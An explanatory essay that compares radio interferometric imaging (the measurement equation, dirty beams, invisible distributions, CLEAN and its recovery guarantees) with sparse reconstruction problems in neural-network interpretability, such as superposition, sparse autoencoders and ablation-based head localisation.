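# Reconstructing a neural network's internals from sparse measurements: what radio aperture synthesis can and cannot lend to interpretability

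## Two reconstruction problems with missing data

Radio astronomers use aperture synthesis to combine signals from many separate antennas into one detailed image. Each pair of antennas yields a number that depends on the whole image, and software reconstructs the image from these numbers, although there are usually fewer of them than pixels. Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of an artificial neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field is needed because engineers specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. Its researchers, too, often have fewer measurements than quantities they want to know.

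The two problems share some algebra, so a method or theorem from one field might help in the other. Astronomers have had algorithms for incomplete data since the 1970s, and mathematicians have since proved that some related methods must succeed under certain conditions. A neural network may or may not meet those conditions.

### More unknowns than equations

Write the unknown quantities as a list x of N numbers and the measurements as a list y of n numbers. The model common to both fields is

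y = Mx + noise,

where M is a matrix with n rows and N columns. Each row is the recipe for one measurement: multiply every unknown by its weight in that row, then add up the results. When n is smaller than N the system is underdetermined. Many different lists x reproduce y exactly, and nothing in y favours one over another.

Nityananda's introductory lecture on radio imaging, *Deconvolution in synthesis imaging*, compares the astronomer to someone solving x + y = 1 for two numbers, x and y. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−3, 4) all work. Choosing among them requires an extra assumption, usually called a prior (Nityananda's term is "a priori information"). If we prefer the smallest sum of squares, the solution is (0.5, 0.5). If we prefer pairs with only one non-zero entry, two solutions remain, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

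A slightly larger case shows a prior that does settle it. Take three unknowns and two measurements:

y₁ = x₁ + x₃
y₂ = x₂ + x₃

Suppose both measurements equal 1. Then the list (1 − t, 1 − t, t) fits them exactly for any t. Of these lists, only (0, 0, 1) has a single non-zero entry, and (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) has the smallest sum of squares.

### What a telescope array measures

Any image is a sum of striped waves of brightness, called Fourier components, each with its own spacing, orientation, strength and crest position. Ideally, a pair of antennas measures one of these waves. The separation between the antennas, called the baseline, determines the spacing and orientation of the stripes, and longer baselines correspond to finer stripes. The measurement is a visibility, a complex number that gives the wave's strength and crest position. In the linear model, x lists the brightness of every pixel,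 y lists the visibilities, and each row of M holds the values of one wave at every pixel. Astronomers know M because they know the antennas' positions.

Eight antennas form 28 pairs, so at any instant they supply 28 complex numbers. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 unknowns. As the Earth rotates, the baseline between each pair turns relative to the sky and adds new measurements, but gaps remain. Nityananda notes that pixels have significantly outnumbered measured baselines in most observations since the arrival of the Very Large Array. Two images that fit the same data differ by a pattern the array cannot detect, called an "invisible distribution".

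The Event Horizon Telescope, whose dishes on four continents produced the first picture of a black hole, faces an acute form of the same difficulty. AAS Nova's *Enhancing the Sharpest Images* explains that infinitely many images match the telescope's measurements, so researchers have to "regularize", or apply a prior, to select one. It also reports that a team led by Paul Tiede fits the image and the instrument's calibration together and explores the whole range of images consistent with the data instead of selecting one. That range still depends on a prior, because without one it would have no limits.

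### What a network contains

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list using constants learned in training, and passes it on. The activation h is the list of d numbers that one layer produces for one input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations of its language model Claude as long lists of numbers between the input words and the output words, and adds that nobody can easily decode them.

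A feature is a variable that the network represents in its activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. A component is a place where computation happens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this distinction and calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model". A researcher can count components from the network's design, but nobody knows in advance how many features there are.

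The components that matter most here are attention heads, which are part of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each position in a text, an attention head computes a weighted sum of information from positions in the text and adds the result to the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

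Ablating a component means switching it off to find out what it contributes. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace a head's output with zeros and test the altered model on a task, such as solving school mathematics problems. They measure the head's importance for that task by how much accuracy falls.

### Three ways to match the fields

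Almost no published work connects interferometric imaging to interpretability. The closest is Wu's *Epistemological Interferometry*, a personal blog post that draws a loose analogy between black hole imaging and the training of language models but gives no measurement model for a network's internals. The two fields do use some related algorithms. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reads features from activations by adapting matching pursuit, which repeatedly finds the best-matching pattern and subtracts it. CLEAN, the standard imaging algorithm in radio astronomy, belongs to the same family, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* takes its method from sparse coding, a branch of signal processing, rather than from astronomy. The three correspondences that follow are therefore an analysis, not an established method, though researchers have carried out parts of each.

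**(a) Features as the sky, with a known dictionary.** Suppose that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = Az.

Here z lists the values of m features, the columns of A are their directions, and A is called the dictionary. The features correspond to the sky, the d activation values to the visibilities, and A to the telescope. When m exceeds d, the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The small example above is such a layer, with three features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues review the theory of this case, which treats reading the features as sparse recovery. The theory applies most cleanly to toy models, where the directions are explicit parameters and only z is unknown. Training determines the matrix A. Researchers can change z by changing the input, but they cannot add rows to A.

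**(b) Features as the sky, with an unknown dictionary.** In a trained network, the directions are usually unknown as well. An astronomer in this position would have to reconstruct the sky without knowing where the antennas stood. Real astronomers have a milder version of this problem, because each antenna has calibration errors. One activation is not enough to recover the directions, so researchers collect activations for many inputs and assume that all of them share one dictionary and each uses only a few of its columns. They usually do this with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations in this way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries of 73,728 directions to activations of only 2,304 numbers in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They chose the number of directions themselves, as 32 times the width of the layer.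 No rule determines the number of features in the way that an array's resolution determines an astronomer's pixel count.

Shi and colleagues distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse in this case. The first is that some decoder can read a feature's value from h, and the second is that a method has found the feature's direction, up to harmless changes of order, sign and scale. The values can be readable even when the data do not determine the directions.

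**(c) Component importances as the sky.** Here x lists how much removing each component changes the score on a task. Each run with some components switched off is one measurement, and its ablation mask, a list of 0s and 1s that marks which components to switch off, corresponds to a baseline. In the small example, the first run switches off components 1 and 3, the second switches off 2 and 3, and each lowers the score by one point. Either component 3 alone matters, or components 1 and 2 both do. Bair and colleagues write the problem in this linear form and estimate the importances of all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B from as few as 100 runs. They assume that only a few heads matter for a given task and that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up.

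| Case | Unknown | Measurements | Matrix | Who sets the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio imaging | Brightness of each pixel | Visibilities | Wave patterns, known from antenna positions | Astronomers, within limits of site and time |
| (a) Known dictionary | Feature values z | The d values of one activation | Dictionary A, known | Training |
| (b) Unknown dictionary | A, and z for every input | Activations for many inputs | Dictionary A, unknown | Training; researchers choose only the inputs |
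| (c) Ablation | Importance of each component | Task score in each run | Ablation masks, known | Researchers |

The linear model is better justified in some rows of this table than in others. For a telescope, it follows from the physics of radio waves under well-understood approximations. For features, it is a hypothesis about how networks store information. For ablations, it is a working approximation, and Bair and colleagues put the interactions between heads into the noise term. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which uses 200 masks to rank 1,152 heads, describes its additive model as "a ranking heuristic" that does not assume heads act independently. An additive model fails, for example, when either of two heads can do a job alone. Removing one head then has no effect, but removing both stops the network from doing the job, and no separate importance scores for the two heads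 can reproduce that pattern.

"Sparse measurement" also means different things in the feature and ablation cases. A researcher can read every activation of an open model exactly, whereas an array leaves gaps in its measurements. In an interview with Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, the vision-model researcher Thomas Fel calls a network a "glass box" and says of its contents, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." In the feature cases, dimensions are scarce. The layer has only d numbers to read for a given input. With ablations, computing time is scarce. Switching off each head of Llama 3.1 8B by itself would take 1,024 runs and give as many equations as unknowns, but Bair and colleagues use fewer runs to save computing time.

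This affects the choice of remedy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, recommends restricting the class of admissible explanations when the data leave too many open, and asking richer questions of the system, usually through more targeted interventions, when several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour. Astronomers can do the equivalent of both, by using a stronger prior or adding antennas, and so can researchers running ablation studies. Researchers recovering the features in a single activation can only use a stronger prior.

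### Fitting the data and recovering the truth

A reconstruction guarantee consists of conditions and a conclusion that must hold whenever they do. In the small example, the conditions are that there is no noise, the matrix is known, and at most one of the three unknowns is non-zero. The conclusion is that the true list of unknowns is the only one with at most one non-zero entry that fits the measurements. This follows because the columns of the matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and none is a multiple of another, so two different lists of this kind can never give the same measurements. The theorems of sparse recovery extend this reasoning to thousands of unknowns and to noisy data.

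Now suppose the truth is (1, 1, 0). The measurements are again 1 and 1, and the search for the sparsest list again returns (0, 0, 1). This list fits the data exactly but is wrong in every entry. The guarantee does not apply because one of its conditions does not hold, but we could not tell that from the data.

Fit is easy to measure because it needs only the measurements, but measuring recovery requires knowing the true answer. Researchers don't know it for the sky or a trained network, so they test recovery on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic activations, each a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover those directions, the true features. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average sparsity. When some features occurred much more often than others,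 as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance of the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, a difference that could not be detected from fit. The autoencoders mostly found the frequent features, which contribute most to a fit score averaged over many inputs.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show the same gap in a trained model. One copy of Claude turns an activation into a text explanation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone, and training rewards an accurate rebuild. Anthropic reports that the explanations become more informative as the rebuilding improves, but that they can still include details that are not in the text Claude was given. Readers can catch these errors by checking that text, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch.

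A problem is identifiable when only one answer fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the lack of this property as the field's deepest statistical problem, and argues that identifiability remains only an analogy in interpretability until researchers state their questions as explicit problems of statistical inference. The linear models above partly do this, since h = Az and the ablation equation are precise enough to prove theorems about. Researchers still have to test whether a trained network satisfies the conditions of those theorems, because a good fit does not show that it does.

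## What a radio interferometer measures and what it leaves undetermined

A telescope's sharpness depends on its width in wavelengths, and radio waves are about a million times longer than light waves. In his Nobel lecture, *Radio Telescopes of Large Resolving Power*, Ryle (1974) estimates that a radio dish working at a wavelength of 50 cm would need to be about 1 km wide to match the unaided human eye. Its surface would have to be accurate to a few centimetres. Ryle's group in Cambridge instead moved small antennas through many relative positions and combined the signals in a computer. The method relies on a relation between the signals at two antennas and the brightness of the sky.

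### From two antennas to one Fourier component

Two antennas observe the same distant source. One small patch of the source is offset l east and m north from the centre of the field, and the baseline between the antennas has east and north components u and v, measured in wavelengths. The wave from the patch travels ul + vm wavelengths further to one antenna than to the other, so the antennas receive the same signal with a phase shift of 2π(ul + vm) between them.

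A device called a correlator multiplies the two signals and averages the product over time. The signals fluctuate at random, but for a single patch the average settles to the patch's brightness I(l,m) times exp(−2πi(ul + vm)), a complex number of length 1 that records the phase shift. Adding up all the patches gives the van Cittert–Zernike relation:

V(u,v) = ∫∫ I(l,m) exp(−2πi(ul + vm)) dl dm

This is the measurement equation of radio imaging. The right-hand side is the Fourier transform of the sky's brightness at the point (u,v).

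One assumption behind this result is that the source is spatially incoherent, meaning that the radiation from any point on it is statistically independent of the radiation from any other (Thompson, Moran and Swenson, 2017, *Van Cittert–Zernike Theorem, Spatial Coherence, and Scattering*). Each antenna receives the sum of the waves from all patches of the source, so the product of two antennas' signals includes a cross term for every pair of different patches. Independence makes these cross terms average to zero, leaving only the contribution from each patch's brightness. Without independence, V would not be a linear function of I. Fomalont (1979), in *Fundamentals and Deficiencies of Aperture Synthesis*, writes that it would be surprising if this assumption failed, except for signals of artificial origin.

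The relation also assumes a small field of view. In a wide field, the part of the baseline that points towards the source also matters, so the equation is no longer a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Sault and Oosterloo, in *Imaging algorithms in radio interferometry*, remark that the two-dimensional form has been "adequate (or tolerated!)" for nearly all radio imaging. The relation also requires that the receiver accept only a narrow band of frequencies and that neither the source nor the instrument change during the observation. The source must also be so distant that its wavefronts arrive flat. For antennas 35 km apart at a wavelength of 1 cm, Thompson and colleagues put the minimum distance at roughly that of the Sun. The equation also fails when individual antennas introduce errors, which a later section covers.

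### Filling the aperture

Astronomers plot each baseline as a point (u,v) in a plane, and call the set of measured points the coverage. Brightness is a real number, so V(−u,−v) is the complex conjugate of V(u,v) and each measurement fills two opposite points. An array of N antennas has N(N−1)/2 pairs. The main array of ALMA, a telescope in Chile, has 50 dishes and therefore 1,225 pairs.

The idea of building an image from such measurements is almost as old as radio astronomy. Thompson, Moran and Swenson (2017), in *Introduction and Historical Review*, trace it to McCready and colleagues, who observed the Sun in the 1940s with an antenna on a cliff, using the reflection from the sea in place of a second antenna. McCready's group recognised that they were measuring a Fourier component and wrote of "Fourier synthesis". In 1954 John Blythe, at Cambridge, built the first instrument that could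 map any arrangement of sources in this way. It combined a long fixed antenna with a small one that he moved to 38 positions.

Sharper images required shorter wavelengths, at which long antennas were too expensive. Two small dishes could replace a long antenna, but Ryle calculated that they would need 5,000 different arrangements to cover an aperture 50 times as wide as a dish. Observing one arrangement a day would have taken "too long for a graduate student's thesis".

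The Earth's rotation removes most of this work, because it turns the baseline between two antennas so that it traces an ellipse in the (u,v) plane. Twelve hours are enough, since the other twelve would only cover the opposite points, which add no new information. Astronomers can fill the whole aperture by changing the antennas' separation along an east–west line on about 50 successive days. Ryle wrote this plan in his notebook in 1954, but no computer of the time could carry out the two-dimensional Fourier inversion. Ryle and Ann Neville tested the method in 1960–61, and the One-Mile Telescope began observing with it in 1964.

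Nityananda explains that if the measurements fill the plane out to the longest baseline, there are as many equations as unknowns at the resolution that baseline sets. Only finer detail is missing. Later arrays such as the Very Large Array no longer filled the plane completely. Fomalont calls undersampling perhaps "the most annoying and fundamental deficiency" of the technique. Typical gaps include a missing wedge of directions and missing short baselines.

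Even a well-filled plane has a hole in the middle, because two dishes of width D cannot stand closer together than D, and at slightly larger separations one can block the other's view. Measuring the broadest structure in a dish's field of view would require a baseline of about D/2. The central point, V(0,0), is the total brightness of the field, which interferometers do not usually measure. *Invisible Structures*, a page from the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), warns that structures larger than the stripe spacing of the shortest baseline are absent from the data. In the images, an extended source often sits in a "bowl" of negative brightness. NRAO's *The problem of short spacings* (1996) recommends adding an estimate of the total brightness, often from a survey with a larger single telescope.

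### The dirty image

The simplest way to make an image is to set every unmeasured visibility to zero and invert the Fourier transform. If the array measured V at the points (uⱼ,vⱼ), and wⱼ is the weight given to each measurement, the result is the dirty image:

I_D(l,m) = Σⱼ wⱼ V(uⱼ,vⱼ) exp(2πi(uⱼl + vⱼm))

Now replace V(uⱼ,vⱼ) with the integral from the measurement equation, writing l′ and m′ for its variables, and move the sum inside the integral:

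I_D(l,m) = ∫∫ I(l′,m′) B(l − l′, m − m′) dl′ dm′,
where B(l,m) = Σⱼ wⱼ exp(2πi(uⱼl + vⱼm))

The function B, called the dirty beam, depends only on the coverage and the weights, so astronomers can calculate it exactly without knowing anything about the sky. The integral is a convolution, which replaces each point of the true image with a copy of the dirty beam scaled to that point's brightness, then adds the copies together.

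With good coverage, B is a narrow peak and the dirty image is a slightly blurred picture. Gaps in coverage add ripples called sidelobes, which for most arrays reach 1% to 10% of the peak, according to NRAO's *Problems with the principal solution* (1996). The gaps determine the shape of the sidelobes. Ryle's 5 km telescope measured 16 regularly spaced baselines at once, and after 12 hours its beam had a central peak 2 arcseconds wide surrounded by rings 42 arcseconds apart. One such observation could map a source smaller than 42 arcseconds. For a larger source, astronomers had to move the dishes to intermediate positions to suppress the rings.

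Changing the weights can improve the beam. Sault and Oosterloo report that robust weighting can cut the noise in a full observation with the Very Large Array by 25%, while widening the central peak by only 3%. But no choice of weights restores a missing wave, because its entry in the data remains zero whatever the weight.

### A sky of four pixels

A one-dimensional sky of four pixels, (I₀, I₁, I₂, I₃), is small enough to work through by hand. Its Fourier components are:

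V₀ = I₀ + I₁ + I₂ + I₃
V₁ = (I₀ − I₂) − i(I₁ − I₃)
V₂ = I₀ − I₁ + I₂ − I₃

The fourth component, V₃, is the complex conjugate of V₁, so it adds no information. Suppose an array measures V₀ and V₁ but not V₂. V₀ is real and V₁ has a real and an imaginary part, so the data consist of three real numbers for four unknowns.

The dirty beam is the dirty image of a single source of brightness 1, placed here in the first pixel. All the source's visibilities equal 1. Setting V₂ to zero and inverting the transform gives the dirty beam, (3/4, 1/4, −1/4, 1/4). The true sky is dark outside the first pixel, but the dirty image shows positive brightness in two of the other pixels and negative brightness in the third.

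The pattern Z = (1, −1, 1, −1) has V₀ = 0 and V₁ = 0, so it and all its multiples are invisible distributions. Here the dirty image is the true sky minus a quarter of Z. Real arrays have many such patterns. NRAO's *The "principal solution" and "invisible distributions"* (1996) takes the term from a paper by Bracewell and Roberts and distinguishes patterns too fine for the longest baseline to resolve from patterns that fall into holes in the coverage. Astronomers accept a blurrier image in place of the unresolved detail, but they have to find plausible values for the holes. The four-pixel sky is missing its finest wave, which is a pattern of the first kind, but the algebra is the same for a hole.

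Now suppose the true sky is (1, 0, 1, 0). The dirty image is the sum of two copies of the beam, one of them shifted by two pixels:

(3/4, 1/4, −1/4, 1/4) + (−1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4) = (½, ½, ½, ½)

The two sources have disappeared into a uniform glow. At least three simple skies fit these data exactly:

| Sky | V₀ (measured) | V₁ (measured) | V₂ (not measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
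| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three has negative brightness, and neither does any mixture of them. The next two sections explain CLEAN and maximum entropy, which select among them in different ways.

### What positivity and a known window add

For the single source, (1, 0, 0, 0), positivity is enough. The measurements are V₀ = 1 and V₁ = 1, and subtracting the real part of V₁ from V₀ gives

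I₁ + 2I₂ + I₃ = 0.

If no pixel is negative, all three of these must be zero, which leaves I₀ = 1. Positivity therefore fixes the unmeasured V₂ at 1. The result is also robust to small errors. If noise made the difference 0.1 instead of 0, the three pixels could sum to at most 0.1. Nityananda gives the two-dimensional version, in which the total brightness and two short-baseline visibilities determine the whole map of a single point source at the field's centre. Adding any invisible distribution would make the map negative somewhere in the empty sky around the source.

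This argument works only if the total brightness, V₀, is known. If V₀ were also missing, (2, 1, 1, 1) would fit the data as well as (1, 0, 0, 0), because a uniform background contributes nothing to V₁.

Positivity also determines the sky only when some pixels are dark. Adding t copies of Z to a sky raises I₀ and I₂ by t and lowers I₁ and I₃ by t. The result stays non-negative as long as t lies between −min(I₀, I₂) and min(I₁, I₃). For (1, 0, 0, 0), both limits are zero, so t must be zero. With a faint background, as in (1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), t can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. For the uniform sky (½, ½, ½, ½), the range is −½ to ½. Positivity excludes less as emission fills the field, because an invisible distribution has more brightness to subtract from. The constraint also applies only to quantities that, like brightness, cannot be negative. The ablation scores of the previous section can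 have either sign, since removing a component may raise or lower a network's score.

Astronomers often know roughly where a source is, and this knowledge can settle cases that positivity cannot. If emission can occur only in the first three pixels, then I₃ = 0 and the equations above give

V₂ = V₀ + 2 Im V₁,

where Im V₁ is the imaginary part of V₁. For the data in the table this gives V₂ = 2, and (1, 0, 1, 0) is the only solution. The answer is only as good as the window, however. An astronomer who wrongly believed that the first pixel was the dark one would obtain (0, 1, 0, 1), which also fits the data exactly.

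A window works the same way on a real sky. Multiplying the true image by a function that is 1 inside the window and 0 outside leaves it unchanged. In the (u,v) plane, this means convolving V with the window's Fourier transform leaves V unchanged, so each visibility is a weighted combination of the visibilities around it. Measured visibilities therefore help constrain the unmeasured ones in the gaps. A narrower window has a broader transform, so it can do this across wider gaps.

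If the window is small enough, there are no more unknowns than measurements. NRAO's *Practical details and problems of `CLEAN'* (1996) cites a result by Schwarz that, without noise, a least-squares fit is unique if the model has no more cells than there are independent measurements, counting real and imaginary parts separately. The four-pixel array supplies three such measurements, which is why a window of three pixels was enough. NRAO's *The use of boxes* (1996) gives a corresponding rule of thumb that the total area of the windows, in pixels, should be less than twice the number of independent visibilities. Noise makes it hard to tell how many visibilities are independent, so the tutorial advises drawing windows tightly around the source.

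Some algorithms use these two constraints directly. Non-negative least squares finds the best fit to the data among images with no negative pixels. Sault and Oosterloo report that it works well on compact sources and on sources too extended for CLEAN but too small for maximum entropy. It can even reconstruct a source from the sidelobes alone if given the source's location.

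## CLEAN: rebuilding the image one point source at a time

Around 1970 the astronomer Jan Högbom had measured only 50 to 60 Fourier components for each of a set of radio sources, and did not know how to turn them into images. Cornwell (2009) recounts in *Hogbom's CLEAN algorithm. Impact on astronomy and beyond* that Högbom tried several approaches before settling on the one he published in 1974 as CLEAN. CLEAN is a deconvolution method, meaning that it estimates the true image from the dirty image and the known dirty beam. It assumes that the sky is mostly empty, with a limited number of point sources that each add a copy of the dirty beam to the dirty image.

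### The algorithm

The sidelobes of every source distort the peaks of the others. As Nityananda explains, the strongest source suffers least from this and does the most damage, so it makes sense to remove it first. Scale the dirty beam so that its peak is 1, and start with a residual image equal to the dirty image. Then:

1. Find the pixel where the residual is largest in absolute value, and call its value r.
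2. Centre a copy of the dirty beam on that pixel, multiply it by γr, and subtract it from the residual. The fraction γ is the loop gain, usually between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Record a point source of brightness γr at that pixel. This is a component.
4. Repeat steps 1–3 until the largest residual is close to the noise level.
5. Convolve the components with a smooth "clean beam", usually a Gaussian as wide as the dirty beam's central peak.
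6. Add the remaining residual.

Step 5 suppresses detail finer than the array can resolve, because the data determine it poorly. Step 6 keeps faint emission that the search did not reach, and shows how strong the noise is. Because of the blurring, the finished image no longer reproduces the measured visibilities exactly.

Subtracting a full beam for every component is slow. Briggs's *High Fidelity Deconvolution of Moderately Resolved Sources* describes a faster version of CLEAN that Clark introduced in 1980. In a "minor cycle", the program finds a batch of components using only the brightest pixels and the central patch of the beam. A "major cycle" then uses a fast Fourier transform to subtract the whole batch from the original dirty image, which corrects the minor cycle's approximation errors. The later Cotton–Schwab version subtracts the batch from the visibilities instead.

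### Four pixels, two answers

The ambiguous four-pixel data from the previous section, which fit (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) equally well, show how CLEAN chooses. Scaled to a peak of 1, the dirty beam is (1, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3) and the dirty image is 2/3 in every pixel. All four pixels tie for the peak. Number them from 0 to 3, start at pixel 0, and use a gain of 1:

| Step | Pixel | Component | Residual afterwards |
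|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | (0, 4/9, 8/9, 4/9) |
| 2 | 2 | 8/9 | (8/27, 4/27, 0, 4/27) |
| 3 | 0 | 8/27 | (0, 4/81, 8/81, 4/81) |
| 4 | 2 | 8/81 | (8/243, 4/243, 0, 4/243) |

The search keeps alternating between pixels 0 and 2, and the components in each add up to 1, so CLEAN converges to (1, 0, 1, 0). If it starts at pixel 1 instead, it converges to (0, 1, 0, 1). The tie-break alone determines which image CLEAN produces, and in a real observation noise would break the tie.

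A smaller gain doesn't help. If the search starts at pixel 0, the residual in pixels 1 and 3 is always the average of the residuals in pixels 0 and 2. That average can't exceed the larger of the two, so the search never visits pixels 1 and 3 unless there is another exact tie.

### What Schwarz proved

Schwarz (1979), in *The Method 'CLEAN'*, summarises an analysis he had published the year before, which treats CLEAN as an old iterative technique for solving linear equations. Let Q be the weighted average of the squared differences between the measured visibilities and those of the components. One iteration lowers Q by

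γ(2 − γ)r².

The reduction is positive for any gain between 0 and 2 and is greatest where the residual is largest. Each iteration therefore fits a single point source by least squares and scales the fit by γ. In the table above, Q starts at 4/3 and the first step lowers it by (2/3)², to 8/9. If the beam is symmetric, no visibility has a negative weight, and there is no noise, the components' visibilities converge to the measured ones.

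This proof shows that CLEAN reaches a good fit, but both four-pixel answers fit well. Schwarz's result on uniqueness is narrower. If the true sources lie exactly on pixels, and a solution fits noise-free data perfectly with fewer components than half the number of measured real values, it is the only such solution. The four-pixel array measures three real values, so the limit is 1.5 components. The result therefore guarantees uniqueness for a single source but not for (1, 0, 1, 0), which has two.

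When baselines are regularly spaced, keeping the number of sources within the limit does not guarantee a unique solution. If we measure only the even-numbered Fourier components of an eight-pixel image, we get four real values. A source in pixel 0 then gives the same data as the same source in pixel 4, even though one source is below the limit of two. Schwarz acknowledges that patterns with the same period as the sampling might go undetected.

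When a window makes the answer unique, CLEAN recovers from a wrong first component. For example, if the window excludes pixel 3 but CLEAN places its first component at pixel 1, later negative components cancel the mistake and CLEAN still converges to (1, 0, 1, 0).

If the data contain noise, a perfect fit would also fit the noise. NRAO noted in 1996 that nobody had produced a noise analysis of CLEAN itself. Even without noise, Schwarz's count does not guarantee that the search will find a sparse answer, though it can be used to certify one after the search ends.

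### When a greedy search must succeed

CLEAN is a greedy algorithm: each iteration takes the best immediate step. Cornwell (2008), in *Multi-Scale CLEAN deconvolution of radio synthesis images*, credits Schwardt with identifying it as a form of matching pursuit. For measurements y = Mx, where every column of M has length 1, matching pursuit finds the column whose inner product with the residual data is largest, subtracts that column's contribution, and repeats. Each pixel of the dirty image is one of these inner products, up to a common scale. CLEAN with a gain of 1 therefore performs the same search, but keeps its residual as an image.

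After each choice, orthogonal matching pursuit also uses least squares to refit the strengths of all the columns chosen so far. This leaves nothing in the residual that any of those columns could fit, so the algorithm never chooses a column twice. CLEAN changes one strength at a time, which is why it had to keep returning to pixels 0 and 2.

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gives a sufficient condition for orthogonal matching pursuit to recover a sparse signal, which also covers basis pursuit, the ℓ1 method of a later section. A simpler and stricter form uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Without noise, orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every list with at most k non-zero entries if

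(2k − 1)μ < 1.

The residual starts as a combination of the k true columns. If we scale it so that the largest coefficient is 1, its inner product with that column is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other k − 1 columns can cancel at most μ. Its inner product with any wrong column is at most kμ. The algorithm therefore picks a true column if kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which is the condition above. Refitting leaves a combination of the same k columns, so the argument applies again at each step, and the algorithm finds all k columns in k steps.

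The argument also covers CLEAN, because subtracting part of a true column leaves a combination of true columns whatever the gain. CLEAN would then place components only at true positions, and by Schwarz's convergence result their strengths would converge to the right values. However, CLEAN only approaches the answer, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit reaches it in k steps.

For an interferometer, the inner product of two columns is the value of the scaled dirty beam at the separation between the two pixels. In the four-pixel example μ is 1/3, so the condition holds for one source and fails for two, which is where the ambiguity begins. Sidelobes of 10% would allow five sources, and sidelobes of 1% would allow 50. But astronomers usually put at least three pixels across the beam's central peak, so neighbouring columns have an inner product of about 0.7, and the condition fails for even two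 sources. CLEAN routinely handles far more complicated fields than this worst-case guarantee covers.

### How far CLEAN can fill a gap

The size of a source limits which missing Fourier components CLEAN can recover. *Analysis of the CLEAN algorithm and implications for superresolution* (Fried, 1995) shows that two components of a source of angular size D are strongly correlated if they lie less than about 1/(2D) apart in the (u,v) plane. An algorithm can estimate a missing component from a measured one within that distance without amplifying the noise much.

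Fried tested this on a simulated line of six antennas with total length L, observing at wavelength λ. Most gaps in its coverage were L/17 wide. The rule predicts that CLEAN can fill gaps of this width for sources up to 17λ/L across. In repeated simulations, the error stayed nearly constant up to about that size and then grew. A direct least-squares solution gave similar errors, which supports Fried's view that CLEAN exploits the same correlation. Fried restricted both methods to a model of limited size, which gave them the same kind of prior knowledge as a window does.

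The same rule applies to superresolution, the recovery of detail beyond the longest baseline. For a source only 3λ/L across, the least-squares solution recovered components out to about 1.15 times the longest baseline. Fried also reports evidence that CLEAN reaches slightly past the limit, but a source N resolution elements wide gains only about half an element's worth of extra detail. Schwarz warns that such extrapolation needs very strong signals.

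### Stripes on extended emission

If the source is a broad, smooth patch, subtracting a narrow beam at its brightest point leaves a hole, and the beam's negative sidelobes raise new peaks around it. CLEAN places later components on these peaks, and the finished image can show false stripes, an invisible distribution at spacings the array did not measure. ATNF's *The SDI CLEAN* explains that the visibilities do not constrain the interpolation between them well enough to prevent this.

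Schwarz produced the effect by running CLEAN on a uniform one-dimensional map. With a gain of 1, CLEAN produced a wave that matched every measured visibility. With a gain of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations, the components were almost uniform, although a residual of about 10% remained. The low gain worked better in this test, but NRAO's *Instabilities* (1996) says that very low gains generally have little effect on stripes. When Schwarz simulated a thin bar with sharp edges, in a direction where the coverage was poor, gains as high as 1.5 recovered it better than low ones. In the discussion printed with the paper, Hamaker objected that an astronomer who didn't already know about the bar would probably have accepted the image without it.

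Other repairs change which image the algorithm tends to produce. *Can CLEAN be improved?* (Cornwell, 1982) reported stripes of roughly 1% of the peak brightness in an image of Sagittarius A, at the centre of our galaxy. Cornwell proposed penalising the sum of squared pixel values, which amounts to adding a spike to the centre of the dirty beam. According to ATNF's *CLEAN Stripes*, astronomers call this the "Prussian helmet" and usually set the spike at about 0.3.

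In the four-pixel example, this spike changes the beam to (1.3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3). The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) no longer gives zero when convolved with the beam, so there is only one solution, about 0.41 in every pixel, regardless of how ties are broken. SDI CLEAN, which turns every residual above a set fraction of the peak into a component at once, would select all four pixels together and converge to (½, ½, ½, ½). Both methods suit a smooth sky but would be wrong if the true sky were (1, 0, 1, 0).

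Multi-scale methods replace some of the points with larger blobs. An earlier version by Wakker and Schwarz ran CLEAN on a smoothed image first and then on finer detail. Cornwell's 2008 algorithm compares several blob sizes, such as 0, 3, 10 and 30 pixels, at every iteration and subtracts the blob with the strongest peak. It multiplies the peaks for larger blobs by a smaller factor, because a large blob placed on a bright point would leave a deep hole around it. Cornwell concedes that the sizes and this factor are arbitrary.

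In one frequency channel of the galaxy NGC 1058, multi-scale CLEAN recovered 3.08 janskys, a unit of flux density. Högbom's version, stopped at the same noise threshold, recovered 0.32 janskys because it left a broad negative bowl around the galaxy.

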